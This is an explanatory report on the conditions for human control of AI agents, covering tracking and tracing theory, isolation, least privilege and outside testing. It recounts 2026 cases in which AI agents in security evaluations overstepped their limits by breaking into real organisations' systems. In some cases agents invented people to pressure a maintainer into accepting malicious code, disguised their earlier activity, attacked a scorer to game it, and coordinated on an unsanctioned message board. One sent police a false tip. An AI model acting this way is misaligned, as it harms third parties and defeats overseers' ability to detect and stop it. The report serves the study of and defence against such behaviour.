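# Isolation, limited permissions and outside testing as conditions for human control of AI systems

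## What does it take for people to control an AI system?

Human control of an AI system means that people can direct what the system does, correct it when it goes wrong and stop it when they choose. People can usually control an ordinary program, because it follows its code and whoever runs it can close it. Control became harder when developers built systems that choose their own steps towards a goal, often faster than a person can follow. Engineers have responded with networks that have no route to the outside, narrow permissions, independent monitoring, records that the system cannot rewrite, rehearsed shutdown, and tests by people who do not work for the developer. Each of these safeguards serves a condition that must hold for people to have control.

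### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to software, called the harness, that lets it take actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running code or sending messages. The harness gives the model a list of tools (search a mailbox, add a calendar entry, make a payment), checks the model's output for a request to use one, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model then produces its next request, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. Permissions determine which tools the harness will run and what it can use them on. They usually depend on credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity and unlock access.

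Suppose a woman asks an agent to move her dental appointment from Tuesday to later in the week. The agent finds the clinic's confirmation in her mailbox, reads her calendar, opens the clinic's booking page and cancels Tuesday. The page then shows that the clinic has nothing free until next month. The harm comes from cancelling before checking for another slot, so a filter that screens text for insults or weapon-making instructions would miss it, as everything the model wrote was polite. Unless someone has restricted its mailbox access, the agent can also read her bank's letters and perhaps send mail in her name, which the errand doesn't require.

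It helps to inspect an AI system's actions as well as its words, but people may not understand the actions they see. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that when language models write changes to a complex program, even the program's developers often do not understand what the changes will do. Someone who watches every such change in real time therefore supervises very little.

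### "Meaningful human control"

This problem first arose in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013 the British government promised Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. Its defence ministry had written in 2011 that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step and could be entirely legal. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, compared the two statements and questioned what the promise guaranteed. Somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, so a weapon could choose its targets with no one watching and still count as "under human control".

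Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Under this proposal, people planning an attack need to know what is in the target area, why the system suggested this object, and what the weapon will do there. A human has to start the attack by a positive action, and those who weigh the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later wrote in a briefing that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

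The phrase spread widely, partly because it was so loosely defined, and defence researchers have since tried to make it more precise. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe its opposite, "nominal" human control, in which an organisation puts a person into the system to satisfy a policy but gives that person too little time, understanding or power to change anything. They build on six dimensions that a NATO team drew up: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and some ability to predict what the system will do. A person can have more or less of each. Even a well-placed operator may fall short on several, partly because, according to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*,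 operators work with incomplete information, decide in a hurry and tend to accept whatever the machine proposes.

Diplomats have had less success in defining human control. Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. The expert group's draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected less to the new wording than to the removal of a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. The group's final report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but still omits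 all four properties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November the treaty's members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The omission matters more than the wording because inspectors could check for predictability and traceability, but would have little to check under a duty of control that leaves them out.

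### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" lacked a theory that engineers could design to. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took one from the literature on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an act when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. If an agoraphobic person sees every reason to go out and help someone in the street but cannot, their mechanism does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person acts through a mechanism that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

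They call one of them *tracking*. The system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is counterfactual: had the reasons or the facts been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. They illustrate it with a program that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and labels new pictures correctly. It turns out that most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was picking up the snow. To track wolves, a program must meet two conditions across a wide range of settings:

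- if the picture showed a wolf, the program would label it "wolf";
- if the picture showed some other animal, the program would not label it "wolf".

A husky in the snow breaks the second condition, even if the system scored well beforehand. The dental agent fails in a similar way. It responded to the word "move", and the order of its steps did not depend on why the woman asked, which was to see a dentist that week.

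*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic control theory, the idea of control that engineers usually work with. Classic control theory looks at the causal link between controller and machine, while tracking concerns the degree to which the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. Those reasons need not be the driver's. An automated car should follow the traffic law that a legislature made, even if its passenger interprets that law differently. Control can also depend on the machine's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if planners give it a lane that cyclists never enter. The same reasoning supports the sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. Developers who cannot make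 an agent handle every situation well can limit the situations it meets.

The other condition is *tracing*. It must be possible to trace the system's actions back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. The analogy is with a drunk driver, who is incapable of driving properly when he crashes but is responsible because he earlier chose to drink. With machines, the chain of responsibility runs through many people, and it can break even if nobody behaves badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no single person meets both parts of the condition. Tracing therefore requires someone who is able and motivated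 to prevent the accident, not just someone to blame afterwards.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* acknowledges that lawyers still find the concept vague. Tracking also depends on whose reasons count, a dispute that engineering will not settle. The two conditions are already useful for AI agents, though, because they explain how someone far from the machine may control it well while a person clicking "approve" may not control it at all.

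### Control and oversight

Policy documents often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood separate them by timing and by level. Control happens before or during operation, at the working level, to prevent failures. Examples include programmed limits, sandboxes, required human approval for payments, and shutdowns. Oversight happens after the event, or is the job of managers and regulators. It uses log reviews, appeals, accident reports and legal liability to detect faults, repair them where possible and give people an incentive to avoid new ones.

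Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before release, counts as oversight rather than control under this distinction, and so does an automatic alarm for odd behaviour. Both help to prevent harm, but only if someone fixes the faults the red team finds or can intervene when the alarm goes off. Manheim and Homewood conclude that all preventive oversight depends on control. A company may describe its tests and monitoring at length without explaining how it would intervene.

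They concede that the distinction depends partly on how managers describe the system. For example, a factory line with a human inspector at the end is either an automated process plus oversight or one larger system with a human control inside it. They ask only that the firm write down which method covers which risk and how that method could fail.

Oversight alone is enough when people can easily undo mistakes. For example, banks catch some fraud late and reverse the transfer. An action is irreversible if, once it is complete, nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable expense or harm. Reviewing such an action afterwards is too late to repair the damage. The lost Tuesday slot is a small example, if another patient has taken it by the time the woman reads her agent's report.

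### The argument from conditions to safeguards

To control an agent, a person has to know what it is doing, because otherwise she could intervene only by luck. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs. People can also control a system without following each action if they know enough to set limits in advance. Nobody watches a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse, for example, but engineers could set its limits because they knew the pump and the conditions it would meet. Boardman and McNeish reach a similar position on military systems. When communications fail, events move too fast for people to react, or one operator has too many machines to follow, limits set beforehand may be the only feasible control, and planners then have to foresee much more.

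A person in control of an AI agent must also be able to limit or stop it, and stopping it must also stop everything it has set going. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence systems, gives a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments and the main screen confirms the order. But a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the job, keeps issuing changes through another service, so the operator lacks control despite the confirmation.

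A person controlling an AI system must also have enough time to notice a problem, decide what to do, get the order through and confirm that it worked before the harm becomes irreversible.

The supervisor relies on instruments such as a log, a screen and a stop command. An agent with broad permissions on the machine where these run may be able to change them, and the effect is the same whether it does so by accident during a clumsy repair or because the stop command stood in the way of its task. The supervisor therefore needs grounds for relying on both the evidence and the stop mechanism. An article in Eurasia Review calls for records from the systems that grant permissions, execute actions and register effects, all protected from the AI under supervision. Where this evidence is missing or unreliable, the article classes control as "unverified" and recommends reducing the agent's permissions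 until someone can show that they are justified. This would reverse the usual practice in busy organisations, which is to carry on until somebody proves there is a problem.

The last step is an independent check. An operator could have full control of an agent without one, but customers, regulators and neighbours would have no reason to believe her. Manheim and Homewood also observe that firms have incentives not to look very hard for their own failures. Operators depend on such checks too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare operators to pilots, who must make sure before a flight that the aircraft will let them do their duty, and can do so only if its designers made the inspection possible.

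Each condition calls for its own kind of safeguard.

| Condition | Safeguards that serve it | In the dental example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knows what the agent is doing | A monitor (a person or program that watches the agent and can raise an alarm or block an action); an audit log, the record from which others can reconstruct events | The woman can see each message and booking as it happens |
| Someone can limit or stop it | Isolation from networks it does not need; least privilege, the rule that it gets only the permissions its present task needs; a shutdown that covers delegated tasks | The agent can open the clinic's page and her calendar, but not her bank's letters |
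| They can do so before the harm is final | Fast detection; shutdown drills; approval before irreversible actions | The harness asks her before it cancels anything |
| The system cannot have altered the evidence or the stop mechanism | Logs and stop controls on separate machines, behind credentials the agent does not hold | The list of actions comes from the harness and the clinic, and the agent's own summary does not count |
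| Others can verify all this | External testing, by people who do not work for the developer | An outside tester tries to get the agent to cancel without asking |

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

To call these conditions preconditions is to claim that people cannot control an AI system without them. Different safeguards can meet the same condition. One developer may use an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside world, while another may get enough protection from an allowlist, which allows connections only to named destinations. The claim also leaves open whether a given system needs controlling. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a text-adventure game whose underlying model already has its own content protections, so supervising the game further would arguably add little. They also warn that developers find it easy to call their own products harmless.

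Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a good outcome, or even a safe one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack, to gain a military advantage. The weapon tracks his reasons and its acts trace back to him, so it is under meaningful human control even though he uses it to commit a crime. A system can also have good instruments but a tired operator who has learned to ignore alarms. For some systems, the conditions may be impossible to meet. Manheim and Homewood doubt that either control or oversight will work for many future autonomous systems, whose risks nobody can list in advance, and they want developers to justify why each method is sufficient against each risk. There is a separate dispute over whether several imperfect safeguards can make up for one another.

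Suppose a developer had trained a model that always did what the relevant people had good reason to want. Safeguards against the model itself would then be unnecessary, but people would still need a way to verify that it was reliable. A spotless record would not be enough, because a model with a flaw that no test had touched would be expected to have one too. The snow-reading program, for example, looked excellent until someone tested it on a husky in the snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include verification in their tracking condition, which asks that a system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. Demonstrating this requires trustworthy records and independent tests, so at least those safeguards have to be in place before anyone claims the model is reliable. Mathematical proof may one day replace some of them, but Manheim and Homewood mention it as research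 in progress.

Some of the other safeguards would stay because they protect against problems that don't originate in the model. Someone can steal a reliable agent's credentials or mislead it with a forged email, and its owner can give it an order she later regrets. Narrow permissions limit the damage in all of these cases. But isolation and approval steps slow the work down, and the case for those that slow it most would weaken as evidence of reliability built up. Developers do not have that evidence yet. Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. In October 2026, after its Claude models had taken unintended actions in tests and in internal use, the AI company Anthropic acknowledged that this training "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own" (quoted in Eurasia Review).

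## What happened in 2026 when AI agents exceeded their limits?

In 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. Most of the known break-ins happened in security tests whose organisers had deliberately switched off some usual protections, so they are weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary products exceed their limits. They are better evidence about safeguards, because the organisations involved have published which safeguards were supposed to work, which were missing and when someone noticed the break-ins.

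### What counts as a control incident

In joint guidance on 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency officially named such events "SI control incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). According to the National Law Review's (2026) summary, an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

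An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page therefore does not count. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. Control incidents can also occur without hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders.

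It is easy to overcount control incidents, because an agent can work autonomously while still doing what its operator wants. In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to get its cloud credentials, and related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). If a person sent that agent to steal the credentials, this was a familiar crime committed with a new tool. It would be a control incident only if the agent had departed from its operator's wishes.

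### The AISI tests

In one case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agents misused access that staff had deliberately given them, without breaking through any barrier.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. Staff ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents had open internet access to download tools and to match what a capable human attacker could do. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

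In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

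In the most serious sequence of events, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent files and messages to real people to get them to run malicious code. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance and with no technical barrier as backup.

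The virtual machines served their purpose of protecting AISI from the agents, in that no agent tried to break out of them or attack AISI. But they did not protect people outside AISI, because the agents had open access to the internet.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI says that monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, but it had none in place. The alert went off because the agent had chosen an unusual type of connection, and an agent that used ordinary web traffic might have continued for longer.

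AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, to a mistake in the prompt that led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Another reason it gives is that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought models with alignment training would need that instruction. These reasons do not fully explain what happened, since in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and exceeded its limits anyway. AISI also cannot yet say when, or how far, the agent's reasoning treated its targets as real. The missing safeguard was fine-grained network controls, which AISI already used in all its other evaluations but had left out of this one because of a judgement about risk made when models were weaker.

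### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI did intend to keep its agents off the internet. In July it was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent worked in a sandbox. Some tasks required software packages, which OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch from a service on its own network instead of from the public internet. Like AISI, OpenAI ran the tests without the filters it applies to its products, to measure what the models could do.

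The agents found security flaws in the package service and used them to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account belonging to a customer of another service, and an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

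OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, but its sandboxes failed to isolate them from one another as well as from the internet. The failure to keep the agents apart made the failure to keep them off the internet much worse, because hundreds of agents could use what one had discovered.

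METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce a flag for any task and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting flags they had not earned. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer in use did not make the check they were trying to get past, so the attack gained them nothing. The early explanation, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* also gave, was that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

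#### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried and failed to get internet access through the package service, which looks like a near-miss under the later US definition. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

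On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the service late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

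Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and the company did both. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or how much it mattered, even though its responders had described it on 27 June. The monitoring tool had worked, and staff had the power to stop the run. But the people who understood what the agents were doing were apparently not the ones deciding whether to carry on, and the information did not pass between the two groups.

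#### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. By then OpenAI's own agents were also attacking its research network, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected the two events. Hugging Face helped by confirming that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found in the agents' possession, and that its own inquiry had turned up an OpenAI address. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

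The attack was attributed nine days after it began and 55 days after 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the package service.

The shutdown continued for days after the first orders to stop. OpenAI began ending the ExploitGym runs shortly after investigating the 19 July alert. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the internal model family behind most of the attack. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic.

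OpenAI later tested whether its normal protections would have prevented the attack. When it gave the model the harness and instructions that it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also applied its automatic review system to recordings from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, after the event, on behaviour it already knew to look for. They also don't help with the problem of how to test a model's full abilities with the protections off.

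The two cases have a common cause. Agents kept working on tasks that looked impossible, with no accepted way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 account for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI's misworded prompts accidentally created the same situation.

### Anthropic's review of old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. It started on 23 July and searched 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found six runs in which models had broken into real organisations, three in all. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the six runs as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional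 company's network and retrieve secret information.

According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, had misunderstood each other about the configuration. Neither company checked every path to the internet before the tests or watched the logs during them. Both could also have read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Claude used basic techniques against weakly protected systems and did not need a sophisticated escape.

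Four of the six runs affected the same company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact. In another run, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the public registry's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one firm's web application.

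Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in its written reasoning and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided again that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress, but warns that the cases were not a controlled comparison. Even in the best case, the model stopped only after it had compromised the company. A model's own judgement may reduce the damage, but here it came too late to replace a closed connection.

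Whether these cases were control incidents under the US agencies' definition is debatable. Claude's instructions were to break in, with no limit on where to look, so it arguably followed them. Anthropic leans towards this view and calls the cases closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure. But the definition also covers implicit limits, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had meant the model to attack a real company. The agencies' examples also include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. On this reading, the cases qualify even though people were to blame for the open connection.

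In August, while compiling material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first review had missed. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and all four cases came from tests by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The common origin is reassuring because it points to one faulty arrangement rather than many, but it also means that a single misunderstanding went uncorrected from January to July, across several models and test scenarios.

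### Government websites and workplace data

Another case arose during ordinary work at Meta, where an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an engineer followed the advice, which was wrong, and for over two hours exposed large amounts of company data, including sensitive user data, to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta gave the event its second-highest severity rating but said that nobody had mishandled user data. The agent had no special access, and a person made the harmful change. Requiring a person to approve the agent's posts would have stopped it from posting without permission, but the colleague might still have approved the bad advice.

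An OpenAI agent bypassed controls on the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that none of the files were patient records. Reportedly, the agent did this on 18 June and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The harm seems to have been slight, but until then the portal's owner had no reason to repair the controls or check what else had leaked.

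On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases that it had found in late September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Claude models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on certain public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide in which it claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, which nobody processed. OpenAI had earlier disclosed unintended activity by its own agents on the websites of the Securities and Exchange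 Commission and the Census Bureau.

Anthropic described the impact of its October cases as minimal. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI development, called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions can be true, because a false witness statement does little harm to a police department if someone discards it but could seriously harm a suspect if no one does. Such a statement is also hard to detect by technical means. The network alarm that exposed AISI's agents reacted to strange traffic, whereas filling in a public form looks like ordinary activity. Anthropic responded by restricting some types of internet access for models in the testing phase of training.

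### How long discovery took

The table covers the cases with a reported start and discovery. The delay is the time from the start date shown to the discovery. For OpenAI, the start date is that of the break-in at Hugging Face's production systems, weeks after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Who discovered it | Delay | Main missing safeguard |
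|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security team, through general network monitoring | 3 days | Limits on internet destinations; live monitoring of the tests |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July (break-in at Hugging Face) | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents | 9 days (55 from the first unauthorised internet access) | Isolation that held; a decision to stop after earlier alerts |
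| Anthropic, three organisations | April (earliest case) | 24 July | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | 85 to 114 days for the earliest case | A check that the internet connection was closed; live monitoring |
| Anthropic, fourth organisation | January | August | Anthropic, while compiling files for METR | 6 to 8 months | The same as in the other three |
| Medicare portal | 18 June (reported) | 10 September (government reportedly told) | – | 84 days until the government knew | Effective access controls on the portal |

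Monitors designed to follow the agents' behaviour did not make the discovery in any of the AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic test cases. AISI and OpenAI were alerted by general security tools that detected side effects, and Anthropic found its cases through a search prompted by a competitor's incident. The long delays came before staff understood what had happened. Once they did, they usually acted quickly. AISI took an hour, and Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began.

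Shorter delays would have helped, but only up to a point. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI now promises to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, which would be a great improvement on nine days. But Anthropic's malicious package ran on 15 systems even though it was public for only about an hour, so an alert after half an hour might have come too late for some of them.

### How far the evidence goes

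Nearly all of this evidence comes from the organisations whose safeguards failed. They have published more than they had to, including some embarrassing details, but they also chose what to look for and what to release. OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood examined, 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. This omission matters because AISI and Anthropic both found that the wording of their own prompts probably affected what happened. Anthropic and AISI have each asked METR for an outside review of their cases.

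The figures also cannot be combined into a single rate. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI counted every action outside the task, while Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems. The conditions also differed, as AISI had given its agents open internet access and a very hard problem. Neither figure is much use for predicting how an office assistant with its normal filters on would behave. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its released products would have blocked the behaviour in its three July cases. That may well be right, but the Meta case happened in everyday work and involved nothing a cyber filter is meant to detect.

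Nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed. METR documented dozens more across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Until they do, a company's count of incidents will depend heavily on how thoroughly it has searched. Anthropic, which searched 481 million transcripts, has the longest list of break-ins in the table.

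## How can an AI system be isolated from networks it should not reach?

Isolation controls an agent by limiting what it can reach, using two kinds of boundary. One separates the agent's programs from everything else on the same computer, and the other limits which networks that computer can contact. A strong boundary of one kind does not make up for a weak one of the other kind. AISI's July tests, for example, used virtual machines but left internet access open.

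Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) grades network isolation and computing isolation separately in interim advice from August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the network scale has four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network, with even the model hosted locally. The computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to an agent on dedicated hardware.

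### Separating an agent from other programs

An operating system partly isolates running programs from each other. Each program runs as a process with its own memory and needs permission from the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data. The kernel blocks many of these requests when they come from a restricted process. An ordinary process has the same access as the person who started it, so someone has to identify everything an AI agent should not touch.

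A container gives a group of processes its own view of the computer, with separate files and network settings. An AI agent inside can install software and delete files without affecting the main system. But all containers on the computer share the same kernel, so a single flaw in the kernel can expose them all. Some developers use WebAssembly sandboxes instead. A WebAssembly program can calculate, but it cannot read a file or open a connection unless the software around it supplies a function for that. This lets developers grant abilities one at a time, although much existing software needs changes before it will run this way.

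A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, a program that imitates the hardware of a separate computer. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's operating system still has to get past the hypervisor. James Mickens and two colleagues at Harvard proposed a stricter version, Guillotine, for advanced models that might act against their operators. It adds hardware enforcement, an air gap and fail-safes. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) compares Guillotine to the containment structures of nuclear power plants.

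An operator can also create a machine for one task and delete it afterwards, which removes any program or changed setting that the agent left on it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, joint US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026), recommends such single-use infrastructure where possible. But deleting the machine does not remove what the agent left elsewhere. In AISI's tests, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left on the public internet.

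### What agent software uses in practice

Many developers of agent software choose the weaker methods. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. In 17 per cent of them, the agent's commands ran directly on the host computer with no isolation. Another 45 per cent used only separate processes, 31 per cent used containers and 7 per cent WebAssembly sandboxes.

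The evidence came from open source code for 67 of the projects and from public technical material for the other three. AI agents helped to find the relevant code under a fixed procedure, but human researchers made the final classifications. The researchers also re-examined 15 projects and initially agreed on 94 per cent of the entries.

These figures count every project equally, so a small experiment weighs as much as a product with a million users. A careful user can also isolate a harness that has no isolation of its own by running it inside a virtual machine. Closed commercial products may differ from this mostly open-source sample. The preprint's figures for containers are also inconsistent, because 89 per cent of projects cannot combine container isolation with structured safety policies, as it reports elsewhere, if only 31 per cent use containers. The shares are best treated as rough.

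### Limiting what the machine can reach

A segmented network groups machines into zones separated by firewalls. An agent that takes over a machine in the testing zone can attack other machines there, but it has no direct route to a payroll system in another zone.

A default-deny allowlist is stricter. The firewall blocks everything except traffic to a gateway, which records each request and forwards only those to approved destinations. The US agencies recommend this arrangement, and the NCSC's advice is similar. Turner reports that for tasks whose destinations nobody can list in advance, the NCSC suggests a gateway that can interpret the type of traffic involved and requires a person's approval for anything outside agreed limits. Approving a destination does not restrict what the agent does there, so the agent could still send data out through an approved website that lets visitors post.

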